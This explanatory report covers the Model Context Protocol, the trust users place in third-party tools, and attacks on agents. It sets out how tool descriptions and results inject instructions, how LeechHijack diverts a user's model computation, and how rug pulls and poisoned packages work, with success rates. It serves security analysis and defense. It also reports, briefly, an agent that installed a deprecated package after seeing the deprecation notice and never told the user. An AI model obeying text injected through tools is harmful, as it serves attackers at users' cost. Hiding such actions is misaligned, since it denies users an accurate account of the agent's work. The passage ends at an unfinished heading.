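# Trust in third-party MCP tools and the covert use of an agent's computation

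## How an agent uses MCP tools and who pays for its computation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and decides what to do at each one. With MCP, the agent can search a mailbox, query a database or look up the weather by calling a tool, which is a function that another program offers. Anyone can write and publish such a program, so users often rely on tools by people they know nothing about. The agent's model acts on whatever those tools return.

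A tool can do its advertised job and, in the same reply, get the user's model to work on someone else's task. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built such a tool and tested it on agents running models from four families. The tool stayed within the permissions the agent already had, and the extra work came out of the user's budget. How this can happen depends on how text passes between a tool and a model, and on who pays each time the model reads it.

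Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. In December 2025 it handed the protocol to the newly founded Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Model Context Protocol (2025) assured users that the Linux Foundation would not dictate the protocol's technical direction, which is still decided by a hierarchy of maintainers. Their posts belong to individuals, so that no single firm can capture the project, and the core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals (Model Context Protocol). An engineer from Amazon Web Services joined the core maintainers in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The foundation has grown quickly and had 305 member organizations on 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). This governance covers the protocol but not the tools, which anyone can publish.

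### One request, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the application that runs the agent, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The host runs one client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server, the program that offers the tools. A host with a file server, a database server and a weather service therefore runs three clients. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the information that server needs for its job. This rule protects the user's conversation from the server, but it places no comparable limit on what the server sends back, any of which can enter the conversation.

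Each server describes its tools in definitions. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. *Tools* gives the example of a weather tool whose one required input is a city name or zip code. A publisher can also add a schema for the output, and annotations, which are the publisher's claims about the tool, for instance that it only reads data. The model uses the definitions to choose a tool for the task, so the host normally puts them into the model's context, the text the model reads before its next step.

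A tool call returns a tool result, which can contain text, images, audio, links, embedded files or structured data. In the weather example, the result is a short report of the temperature and sky conditions in New York. If the publisher has supplied an output schema, the structured data must conform to it, but the text field can hold any words.

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) follows a request for a cryptocurrency transfer from the installation of the server to the final answer. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a user asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting. This may require it to check a calendar, find recent Slack messages, find related emails and read documents in Google Drive. Suppose an agent does these four things one after another.

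1. Each client asks its server for a list of tools, and the host collects the definitions.
2. The user types the request. The host combines it with its own instructions, the tool definitions and any earlier conversation, and sends all of this to the model.
3. The model replies with a tool call: the name of the calendar tool and the date to look up.
4. The client passes the call to the calendar server. The server runs its code, perhaps contacting some outside service, and returns a result.
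5. The host adds the call and the result to the context and sends the whole of it to the model again. The model now reads the calendar entry along with everything else and chooses its next step, here a search of Slack.

The cycle repeats for the emails and the documents. When the model has enough information, it writes an answer instead of making another tool call, and the loop ends. Four lookups and one answer take five model calls. An agent that requests several lookups in one step will need fewer calls.

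The model decides when to stop, usually under some cap that the host sets, and it decides on the basis of the context. A calendar entry that mentions an attached agenda may well prompt one more lookup. In this way a server can influence how many model calls take place even though, in the ordinary loop, it never calls the model itself. (An older feature, sampling, does let a server request a model call directly; Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated it in July 2026 but will keep it working for at least twelve months.)

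A person can interrupt the loop if the host allows it. The maintainers recommend that hosts show when the agent is invoking a tool and let the user refuse it, but they leave the design of the interface to the host. A user who approves a calendar lookup approves the call before the tool has returned a result.

### Where tools come from and who can read their code

The official MCP Registry is a directory whose entries give each server's name, a description, and instructions for finding and starting it. The code itself is stored in package registries that developers also use for other software, such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub. An entry may instead give the web address of a remote server, which somebody else runs. Many users find tools through separate listing sites such as Smithery, MCP.so and Glama.

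The MCP Registry is growing fast. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found 16,548 servers in it on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 in August. The two August figures could both be right, because at Afsar's rate of growth the registry would have reached Kraishan's figure around 9 August.

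Both figures count listings, and many listed servers do not start. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that npm distributes for local use and tried once to start each one, without credentials or repairs. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange with his test client. Another 150 failed to start properly and 53 required credentials. A few more might have started on a second attempt, so 48.8% is a lower bound on the share that could run. Among those that ran, the median server offered eight tools and the largest offered 300.

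Who can inspect a tool depends on where it runs. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three deployments.

When everything is local, the agent and the tools run on the user's own machine. The user or a security team can read the code, at least if the publisher ships source code rather than a compiled binary. Zhang and colleagues treat the tools in this arrangement as threads inside a single process that share its network access. In MCP's own diagram, local servers are outside the host process, but the code is on the user's disk in either case. Reading that code has two practical limits. First, Song and colleagues explain that the common launch commands npx and uvx can fetch a fresh copy of the package at every run, so the code that runs may differ from the code someone reviewed. Second, a local server may do little more than forward requests to an outside service, as the server in their cryptocurrency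 example does when it calls a wallet provider. The local code then shows where the request goes but not what the service does with it.

In the hybrid arrangement, the agent runs on the user's machine and the tools run on a remote one. The publisher, and anyone the publisher shows it to, can see a tool's code. The user sees the tool's definitions, calls and results. A public code repository is of limited help because the user does not administer the remote machine and so cannot directly check which version it is running.

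When everything runs in the cloud, a provider operates the agent, which the user reaches through an interface, and the tools run on that provider's infrastructure or someone else's. The host's operator can log the traffic between agent and tool, but the user may see only part of it. Whether the operator can also read the tool's code depends on whether it hosts the tool. The user can inspect even less than in the hybrid case, because the host is also out of reach.

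The share of registered servers available only as remote services rose from 42.6% in Afsar's July count to 49.7% in late August, while the share available only as packages to install fell from 50.4% to 43.6%. Another 5.1% offered both in late August. Afsar cautions that two counts 39 days apart do not establish a trend. Still, users of about half the registered servers never have a copy of the code that runs.

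Outside reviewers do somewhat better, because a publisher can run a service remotely and also post its source. Kraishan found a usable link to a GitHub repository for 79.4% of servers and fetched code for 66.3%, leaving about a third unexamined. The registry cannot fill that gap, since none of the 72,606 version records Kraishan collected contained tool definitions. To see the tool description a model receives, one has to find it in the source code or connect to the server and request it.

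### Why each further step costs more

The publisher pays to run the server when a tool is remote, and the user pays when it is local. Whoever supplies the agent's model bears the expense of the model calls, however long a tool's reply is and however many further steps it leads to. A developer using a commercial model pays for tokens, the units of text, often shorter than a word, in which providers measure input and output. A subscriber to a chat service uses up an allowance, and someone who runs an open model at home uses their own processor time and electricity. These are all forms of compute budget that belong to someone other than the tool's publisher.

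The bill rises faster than the number of steps. A language model normally keeps no memory between calls, so the host resends the accumulated context each time. It sends the calendar entry from the first lookup with the Slack messages, again with the emails, and again with the documents.

For the meeting request, suppose the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request come to 4,000 tokens, and each lookup adds 1,000 more for the tool call and its result. These figures are hypothetical.

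| Model call | Input tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| 6 (one extra) | 9,000 | 39,000 |

By the fifth call, the context is 8,000 tokens long, but the model has processed a total of 30,000 input tokens. A sixth call adds 9,000, or 30% of the total so far, though only 1,000 of those tokens are new. If the first call has *a* input tokens, each later call adds *b* to the context, and there are *n* calls, the total input is *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. With the same figures, ten calls use 85,000 input tokens and twenty use 270,000. Output tokens are additional and usually have a higher price per token.

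The length of a result matters for the same reason. If the calendar server returns 2,000 more tokens than expected, the model reads them again at each of the four remaining calls, which adds 8,000 tokens to the bill, nearly as many as an extra call. If they came in the last result before the answer, the model would read them only once, adding 2,000.

Providers reduce this effect with prompt caching, which stores the work done on the beginning of an input so that they can charge less when the next input starts with the same text. To support caching, Model Context Protocol calls for servers to list their tools in a consistent order, since reordering the definitions near the start of the context would break the match. Suppose, again only for illustration, that repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price. Of the 30,000 tokens in the example, 8,000 are new and 22,000 are repeats, so the five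 calls cost as much as 10,200 ordinary tokens. The sixth call then costs as much as 1,800 ordinary tokens instead of 9,000, which still adds about 18% to the bill.

Hosts and tool designers can also keep the context short. The July 2026 version of MCP made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer needs to remember earlier requests to handle the next one. A server that tracks a shopping basket, for example, gives the model a short reference to it, and the model passes that reference back in later calls. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, points out that this adds little to the context as long as the data itself stays outside the conversation. If an agent keeps its intermediate results in the conversation, the context grows as the exchange continues.

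Bills have not so far fallen with token prices. At a conference in Tokyo in September 2026, the foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said that token prices had fallen by more than 90% over the previous year while consumption had risen around fiftyfold or more, according to @IT's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*. These are round numbers from a keynote speech and deserve some caution. If they are right, a tenth of the price and fifty times the volume would make total spending about five times what it was a year earlier.

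## What an agent trusts when it adds a third-party tool

A user who adds a tool relies on its publisher in several ways and has usually checked none of them. Zhang and colleagues call this implicit trust and treat it as a single assumption, that tools behave as advertised. It is more useful to split it into five, because each can be false while the others are true:

1. The publisher is who it claims to be.
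2. The code matches the tool's description and does nothing else.
3. The results are honest.
4. Later versions will be as honest as the one the user first installed.
5. So will the other software packages that the tool depends on.

### The publisher and the code

In September 2025, an npm package named postmark-mcp was available for connecting agents to Postmark, a commercial service for sending email. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package was a copy of Postmark's own MCP server on GitHub. Postmark had not published that server on npm, so anyone could take the name.

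The publisher seems to have been a real person. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, describes a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. A user who looked him up would have found nothing wrong. Only the link to Postmark implied by the package's name was false. Users who believed it gave a stranger the outgoing email they meant to give the company.

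A publisher using its real name may still ship code that does more than described, and the directories where users find tools do little to catch this. Song and colleagues submitted a weather server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. It contained a hidden function that stood in for an attack, and they stated in its documentation that the server simulated malicious behavior. All three sites accepted it without a warning, and Glama labeled it "safe to use". The test is weaker evidence than it looks because the hidden function was harmless, so a scanner searching for dangerous operations would have found none. But anyone who read the documentation would have known the server's purpose.

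A tool's code can also accidentally do more than its description says. Anthropic once published a reference server that lets an agent control a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a flaw that security researchers at Glow Labs found in it. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions, to get the agent to start any program on the user's machine instead of the browser. The user agreed to web browsing but in effect installed a tool that runs commands. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaw.

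### The results

A tool can run exactly the code its publisher posted and still return false information. Suppose a user asks for the price of the cryptocurrency ether and the tool returns a figure 10% below the market. The user may sell for too little, and the agent can't detect the error from the model's context unless it checks a second source.

Song and colleagues use this example, but in their experiment the wrong price came from an instruction in the tool's description, which told the model to lower the price before reporting it. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded in 64% of attempts on average across five models, ranging from 10% with Llama 3.1 70B to 97% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models explicitly refused in only 8% of attempts. All five date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not apply to current models. But a server that returned a false price itself would not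 need the model to follow an instruction, so a more cautious model would help only if it checked the price elsewhere.

A tool's results can also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, and someone other than the tool's publisher may have written it. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for recent social media posts about a security conference. One of the posts the search tool returns contains instructions addressed to AI assistants. The agent follows them, reading a private file and emailing it to the attacker, even though every tool involved works as intended. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found that 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) could be used in such an attack.

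So honest results require more than an honest publisher. They also require that the websites, mailboxes and forums the tool draws on contain nothing hostile. (LeechHijack relied on the same weakness, a result that the model takes for part of its task, to obtain unrelated work from the model.)

### Later versions and dependencies

The copied Postmark code worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same version and method. A user who had read all the earlier code would have been right to approve it, but their emails would still have been copied to the publisher after the update.

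Koi's account suggests that such a package can earn trust over months. But The Hacker News dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious release to 17 September, so the 15 clean versions took about two days. A publisher can quickly produce a long list of releases that looks like a track record.

Koi's estimate of the damage also deserves caution. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, counted each of those as an organization, and arrived at 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and it sells a product that detects such packages. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, some presumably of the clean versions.

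Security researchers call this kind of change a rug pull. Song and colleagues point out that MCP does not forbid a server from changing the tool descriptions it registered when the user connected it. A local user gets the changed version with the next fresh download, and a remote user gets it with the next call.

Attackers have used the same method on a larger scale with skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent to do a task. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers cloned existing skills under similar names on Skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. They waited for people to install the copies, then added instructions to steal credentials. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes malicious code that targeted more than 100 file locations where developers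 keep keys to cloud accounts, databases and package registries.

According to Zenity, a security vendor, one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity could not say how many people the attack affected. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills it reported, but anyone who had already installed one must delete it by hand.

Most tools also contain code that their publishers did not write. A server written in Python may import a dozen packages, each with its own publisher and updates. On 19 May 2026, three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month, appeared on PyPI and remained there for some hours. Importing any of them ran code that stole credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks such attacks, concluded that a legitimate publisher account does not guarantee that a release is legitimate. Durabletask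 is not an MCP server, but any tool that imported one of those versions would have run the malicious code, even if the tool's own publisher was honest. Keeping a tool at one version does not fully solve the problem, because its dependencies may still change.

### Who does the checking

The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required users to understand and consent to all access to their data. Song and colleagues tested how well people judge tools when the decision is left to them. They built a mock directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and recruited 20 participants through universities, research institutes and personal referrals. Most were developers, researchers or students, and 18 had some familiarity with MCP.

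In the first task, the participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent without being warned that some were malicious. They chose 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. That rate, 75%, is close to chance, since a person who drew three of the 13 servers at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time. So the malicious servers had no special appeal, but the participants' judgment gave no visible protection against them.

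The researchers next told the participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to identify which ones. One participant, a developer who also worked in security, found all four, while eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, close to the 1.23 expected from four random guesses, although some may have named fewer than four. Expertise helped. The six participants with a security role made 13 of the 23 correct identifications, even though one of the six made none.

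Finally, the participants learned which servers were malicious and had to explain how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four, and only one person explained the rug pull, which is unsurprising because the harmful part of that attack can arrive after the inspection.

The study was small, and the participants knew that the directory was a simulation, which may have made them less careful than usual. But ordinary users know less about software than these participants did, and the interviews give reason to doubt that people are more careful in daily use. Nine participants admitted that they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five habitually switched on automatic approval. Fourteen said that star ratings, verified badges and similar assurances could increase their trust.

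Zhao and colleagues doubt that attackers can easily get people to install an unverified server, and they consider studies that assume this unrealistic. A mock directory with nothing at stake is weak evidence against their view. The downloads of postmark-mcp are better evidence, even if some came from automated systems, because that package was circulating within days with nothing more than a borrowed name.

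Sometimes the agent picks the tool. If a developer tells a coding agent to set up access to GitHub, the agent has to supply a package name. Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real sessions in which an agent had suggested or installed a deprecated MCP server, one its maintainers have retired. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the name from its model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package. In the GitHub example, the agent passed over GitHub's own server and chose an old Anthropic reference server from an archived repository. The flawed Puppeteer server is another of these retired reference servers, and its maintainers told Glow Labs that no fix would come from that repository.

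The 98% does not measure how often agents make this mistake, because Glow Labs looked only at sessions that involved a deprecated server. Glow Labs also counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, which suggests that these servers are still widely used. The download count overstates the number of users, since one machine may download the same package many times. Telling the agent to look up a package before installing it may not be enough. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and never told the user.

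These servers came from a genuine publisher and their code has not turned malicious, but nobody will fix its flaws. A user who refuses all updates is protected from a malicious update like the one to postmark-mcp, but keeps every flaw in the version they have.

### What a tool can do once it runs

The harm from a bad tool depends on what it is able to do. Zhang and colleagues offer a rule about this:

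A → T ⇒ Cap(T) ⊆ Cap(A)

Here *A* is the agent, *T* is the tool, and Cap(*x*) is the set of *x*'s capabilities. The first arrow means that the agent calls the tool. In words, when an agent calls a tool, the tool's capabilities are a subset of the agent's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that if the agent has network access, the tool inherits it.

That conclusion does not follow from the rule, which sets an upper limit on what the tool can do but does not show that the tool receives any particular capability. Suppose an agent can read files, run commands and use the network. The tool could have any of eight sets of these capabilities, from none to all three, and still satisfy the rule. Four of the eight lack network access.

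The conclusion is still often true, for a reason that Zhang and colleagues give separately. Users generally grant permissions to a whole local process, so every tool inside it has the agent's network access. This is a stronger claim than the rule makes. The result is usually the same when the server runs as a separate process, because a program that the host starts normally has the user's rights. An administrator could change this by running the server in a container with no network connection. The tool would then have no network access, even though the rule would still hold.

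The rule that a tool gets its capabilities from the agent does not hold for remote servers. A remote weather service has its own network connection and storage, and perhaps a private database that the agent cannot reach. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a remote tool has its own network access, which the user does not delegate. This is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule.

A local tool can also hold something that the agent lacks, such as an API key, a secret code that gives software access to an account. The software developer Simon Willison, in *My comment on MCP was always a bad idea?*, lists among MCP's benefits that it can handle authentication without giving the agent direct access to API keys. An email tool with its own key can send mail, while the agent can do so only by calling the tool. This is a large part of why people add tools. Counting everything an agent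 can do through its tools among its own capabilities would save the rule, but only by raising the upper limit with each new tool, so that it no longer limited anything.

Design choices partly determine how much more a remote tool can access than its user can. AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* describes a Microsoft product in which tools can contact other services under the user's identity. Such a tool should have no more access to those services than the user has, while a tool with its own service account may have much more.

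Defenders can reasonably treat the rule as the worst case for local tools and assume that a tool can do whatever the user's account can do, unless something restricts it. The rule is not a reliable worst case for remote tools. LeechHijack does not depend on the rule, because the tool only had to contact its publisher and return text to the model.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed the principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with the smallest set of privileges it needs for its job. A local weather tool needs only to contact one weather service, but with ordinary permissions it can also read the user's documents. Zhao and colleagues name two root causes of the attacks they study. One is that MCP has no fine-grained way to restrict what a tool call may do, and the other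 is that nothing isolates the text a tool brings in from the agent's decisions about which tool to call next.

Skills are worse than MCP servers in this respect. An MCP server is a separate program, so an administrator can confine it. Unit 42, the research unit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a skill has no such separation from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions.

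Least privilege would have prevented some of these failures but not others. If the Puppeteer server could start only a browser, its flaw would be much less dangerous. But postmark-mcp needed permission to send email, and the stolen copies went out as blind copies of messages it was allowed to send. Blocking its access to files, commands and other websites would not have stopped it. Somebody would have had to compare the recipients the user chose with those on the email actually sent.

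### The dispute over command execution

If a tool does harm, it is often unclear who should have prevented it. Anthropic and OX Security, a software security vendor, disagree about this. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that Anthropic made a dangerous design decision at the core of MCP. The argument concerns STDIO, the local transport a host uses to start a server on the same machine and exchange messages with it. The host starts the server by running a command from its configuration. OX Security found that all of Anthropic's implementations work this way, whatever the programming language.

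The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research agent that let users configure their own MCP server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that any command a user entered ran on the machine hosting GPT Researcher, even when no MCP server started. The researchers suspected an adapter from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, but then traced the cause to Anthropic code that the adapter used. GPT Researcher's developers had therefore inherited the problem from a dependency of a dependency.

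OX Security says it made over 30 disclosures to affected projects, which led to ten entries rated high or critical in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It also says it ran commands on six live company services. The vendor estimates that 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers are exposed, but these figures do not count attacks.

LangChain and Anthropic replied that this was expected behavior. Anthropic did not consider it a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly permit the change to the configuration file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters, but left developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security answered that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to find and fix a flaw in official code they trust.

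The two sides agree about what the code does. Starting a local server means running a command, so Anthropic could not remove the behavior entirely without removing local servers. Anthropic's defense is sound when the person who edits the configuration owns the machine, because that person could run the command anyway. MCP began in this setting. Nate Barbettini, an MCP contributor, explains in TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* that MCP's early design drew heavily on a protocol meant for software on one's own machine.

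The defense is much weaker for a hosted service like the one OX Security tested. There, a visitor supplies the command but somebody else owns the machine, so the visitor's permission doesn't protect the owner.

If more than 30 disclosures stem from developers letting visitors supply commands, a safer default in the official code, such as a list of permitted commands, would probably prevent more harm than warning each developer. Anthropic can still fairly say that the service's developer should never have allowed this. Asking users for permission also does little to protect their own machines if nearly half of them stop reading the requests, as Song and colleagues' interviews suggest.

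The protocol has since moved further toward Anthropic's position. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July 2026 version as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. However, 80% of the users in Song and colleagues' study thought that the platforms listing MCP servers should act as gatekeepers. Those platforms' policies do not settle who is liable when a listed server is malicious.

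## Misuse that breaks no permission

Postmark-mcp and LeechHijack both did harm without doing anything their permissions forbade.

Misuse within permissions is harmful use of access that somebody validly granted. An act counts if it meets three conditions:

1. The permissions set in the software allow every step.
2. The act serves someone else's purpose, and the user has not agreed to it.
3. The user pays for it in some way, for instance in money, privacy or bad advice.

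Compute diversion is the variety in which the user pays in model calls.

Zhang and colleagues call this kind of misuse "implicit toxicity" and contrast it with the "explicit toxicity" that most earlier research on agent security studied.

| | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The attacker breaks or widens them | The attacker stays within them |
| Visible behavior | Malicious or harmful output | Unrelated work inside normal responses |
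| Detection | Policy checks and anomaly detection can find it | It looks like ordinary variation between runs |
| Harm | Immediate damage or leaked data | Gradual loss of computation and money |
| Examples | Prompt injection, system compromise | LeechHijack |

An attack can be implicit in one row and explicit in another. Postmark-mcp stayed within its permissions, which is implicit, but it leaked data immediately, which is explicit. The row on detection is a claim about current defenses, so it cannot be part of a definition. Zhang and colleagues also caught some of their own attacks by having a language model read the agent's logs. The three conditions above use only the row on permissions, so they cover postmark-mcp as well as LeechHijack.

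### Confused deputies and poisoned tools

Norm Hardy described an early example of a similar problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

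An agent that does work for a tool's publisher is also a confused deputy. The publisher has no right to call the user's model, but the agent does, and it exercises that right on the publisher's behalf without detecting this. Hardy's remedy was to make the user give the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler would never use its own rights on a user's behalf. This remedy is hard to apply to an agent because every model call uses the user's account, regardless of who wrote the text that prompted it. Somebody would first have to record which text caused which call.

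Not all misuse within permissions involves a confused deputy. Postmark-mcp didn't confuse anyone into acting for it. Its own code added the blind copy.

Prompt injection is a way of confusing the deputy, and tool poisoning is a special form of it. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts instructions in a tool's definition, usually in its description, and they enter the context when the host connects to the server. Song and colleagues' experiment produced false cryptocurrency prices this way. LeechHijack's tool can have an innocent description because the extra task arrives later, in a result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, note that earlier injection texts lose most of their effect when an attacker moves them from a tool's results to its description. A clean description is therefore limited reassurance, since attackers may find it easier to inject instructions through the results.

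Li and colleagues study an attack they call implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The poisoned tool's description steers the agent away from the tool the user needs and toward a more powerful one on an honest server. In their example, the user asks to read a file, and the agent instead uses a legitimate file-writing tool to alter an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

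They automated the attack with three language models: one drafted the descriptions, one judged whether they looked malicious, and one simulated the victim. They then ran 548 test cases, built on real MCP servers, against 12 agent settings. The attack's success rate ranged from 7.4% with Qwen3-8b to 84.2% with GPT-3.5-turbo. Switching on a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it acts, made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable. For the largest Qwen3 model, the attack's success rate rose from 16.5% to 45.3%. None of the models is recent, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the result gives little support to the hope that models will detect such descriptions if they reason more before acting.

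Li and colleagues use "implicit" to mean that the agent never calls the attacker's tool, while Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that the attack breaks no permission. Zhang and colleagues' attack, LeechHijack, works only if the agent calls the attacker's tool. A log of the tools an agent called would therefore include the attacker's tool in LeechHijack but not in the attack described in *MCP-ITP*.

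### Why an access check has nothing to refuse

The case that access checks cannot stop compute diversion rests on a short argument.

1. A permission combines an action with a resource, such as reading a folder or sending requests to a network address.
2. It leaves out the purpose of the action.
3. Compute diversion uses only permitted actions on permitted resources.
4. An access check compares an attempted action with the permissions, so it finds nothing to refuse.

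In the calendar lookup, the user lets the agent call the calendar tool and lets the host call the model. The tool returns the day's meetings along with an unrelated question. The host sends both to the model, which answers the question, and the agent passes the answer to the tool in its next call. A legitimate lookup that needs a follow-up call goes through the same steps.

Zhang and colleagues express this in symbols. If *T* is a tool and *x* its input, the agent expects the result *f*(*x*). The malicious tool returns *f*(*x*) + δ, where δ is the extra task and the plus sign is used informally, as when an exam question is added to a weather report. The permission check fails to catch δ because it covers only whether the agent may call *T* with input *x*, not what the tool returns.

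The first two premises are true of ordinary file and network permissions, and of the prompts in which a host asks the user to approve a tool call, but not of every possible system. European data protection law restricts the use of personal data to specified purposes, and in 2005 Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li proposed a database that checks the purpose of each query against the purposes allowed for the data. An agent could similarly declare a purpose before each model call. But a hijacked agent mistakes the extra task for part of the user's request, so it would declare the user's purpose for that task too.

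The third premise is true only in some setups. If an administrator lets a local weather tool contact only an independent weather service, an access check will stop the tool from fetching new tasks from its publisher's server. The user's restrictions do not apply to a remote tool's network connection, so the argument is strongest for servers available only as remote services.

The argument also leaves out one kind of permission, a limit on quantity. A cap on model calls would block any call that exceeds it, whatever the call's purpose. This would restrict how much computation a publisher can take, even though the cap doesn't identify whose work the agent was doing.

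### Is it only prompt injection?

The method is ordinary prompt injection with a different aim, since the model mistakes planted text for part of its task. Zhang and colleagues' table is misleading here because it contrasts LeechHijack with a category that includes prompt injection as an example.

Prompt injection is a way of getting a model to act, while misuse within permissions depends on whether the resulting act was allowed. An attack can be one without the other. The malicious social media post in Zhao and colleagues' example was both, because the agent was allowed to read the private file and to send email. If the post had told the agent to open a folder it wasn't allowed to access, the attack would still have been prompt injection, but an access check would have stopped it. By contrast, postmark-mcp misused its permissions without prompt injection.

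The attacker's aim affects which defenses work. Many protections against prompt injection guard the final, harmful step, for instance by asking the user to confirm a payment or by blocking an outgoing message that contains a password. An attack that only diverts the agent's computation may have no such step. Zhang and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a public test of academic and professional knowledge, as their extra tasks, and a filter that looks for dangerous requests would let these through. A defense that reliably kept models from treating a tool's results as instructions would work against both kinds of attack.

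So Zhang and colleagues overstate how new their method is. Their point about access checks still holds, and it also applies to many older prompt injections.

### What the user agreed to

Another objection is that the diverted work is plainly unauthorized. Someone who installs a calendar tool agrees only to calendar lookups, even if no software rule forbids other uses. Similarly, a cleaner with a key to a house is not entitled to hold parties there.

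Zhang and colleagues use "authorized" in two senses. Their abstract contains both "authorized but harmful behaviors" and "unauthorized workloads". Both phrases are defensible, because the software authorized the access but the user did not authorize the work. The argument about access checks depends only on authorization by the software. It shows that a check will not refuse the act, but not that the act is legitimate.

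American courts have faced the same gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the federal computer crime statute, because he was allowed to open those records, even though he did so for a bad reason. The ruling suggests that a victim of compute diversion should not assume the statute applies just because the use was "unauthorized" in the everyday sense. The diversion may still be illegal under other laws, such as those against fraud.

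The objection is correct, which is why the definition requires that the user has not agreed. It is hard to find out what the user did agree to, because few people write down what they expect of a tool. The best available record is usually the tool's own description, which the publisher wrote.

### Web servers that computed for strangers

Putting other people's computers to work without breaking into them is older than language models. In *Parasitic computing* (*Nature*, 2001), Albert-László Barabási, Vincent Freeh and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame made web servers around the world help solve a logic problem without the servers' owners knowing.

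The researchers used the checksum in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Each TCP packet includes a number calculated from its contents. To protect against transmission errors, the receiving machine repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the numbers do not match. The researchers built packets in which the numbers would match only if a candidate solution to part of the problem was correct. They could tell that a candidate was correct if the server replied, because it discarded packets with wrong candidates without replying. The reply was usually an error message, since the packet's contents were not a valid web request.

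Anyone may send packets to a public web server, which routinely checks them. An owner could not have refused this work without also refusing normal traffic. The experiment meets the first two conditions for misuse within permissions but barely meets the third, since each server lost only the computation needed for a few checksums and a short reply.

Parasitic computing was also inefficient. The researchers acknowledged that preparing and sending a packet took more computation than the server contributed. With a language model, the balance can be reversed. A one-sentence question takes almost no computation to send, but answering it may require the model to read thousands of tokens of accumulated context. The inefficiency that kept parasitic computing a curiosity is therefore a weaker protection for agents.

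Another difference is that the web servers' owners had no relationship with the researchers. A user chooses an MCP tool for a stated job, so a publisher who diverts the agent's work also betrays an expectation the publisher created.

### Wordy tools and advertising

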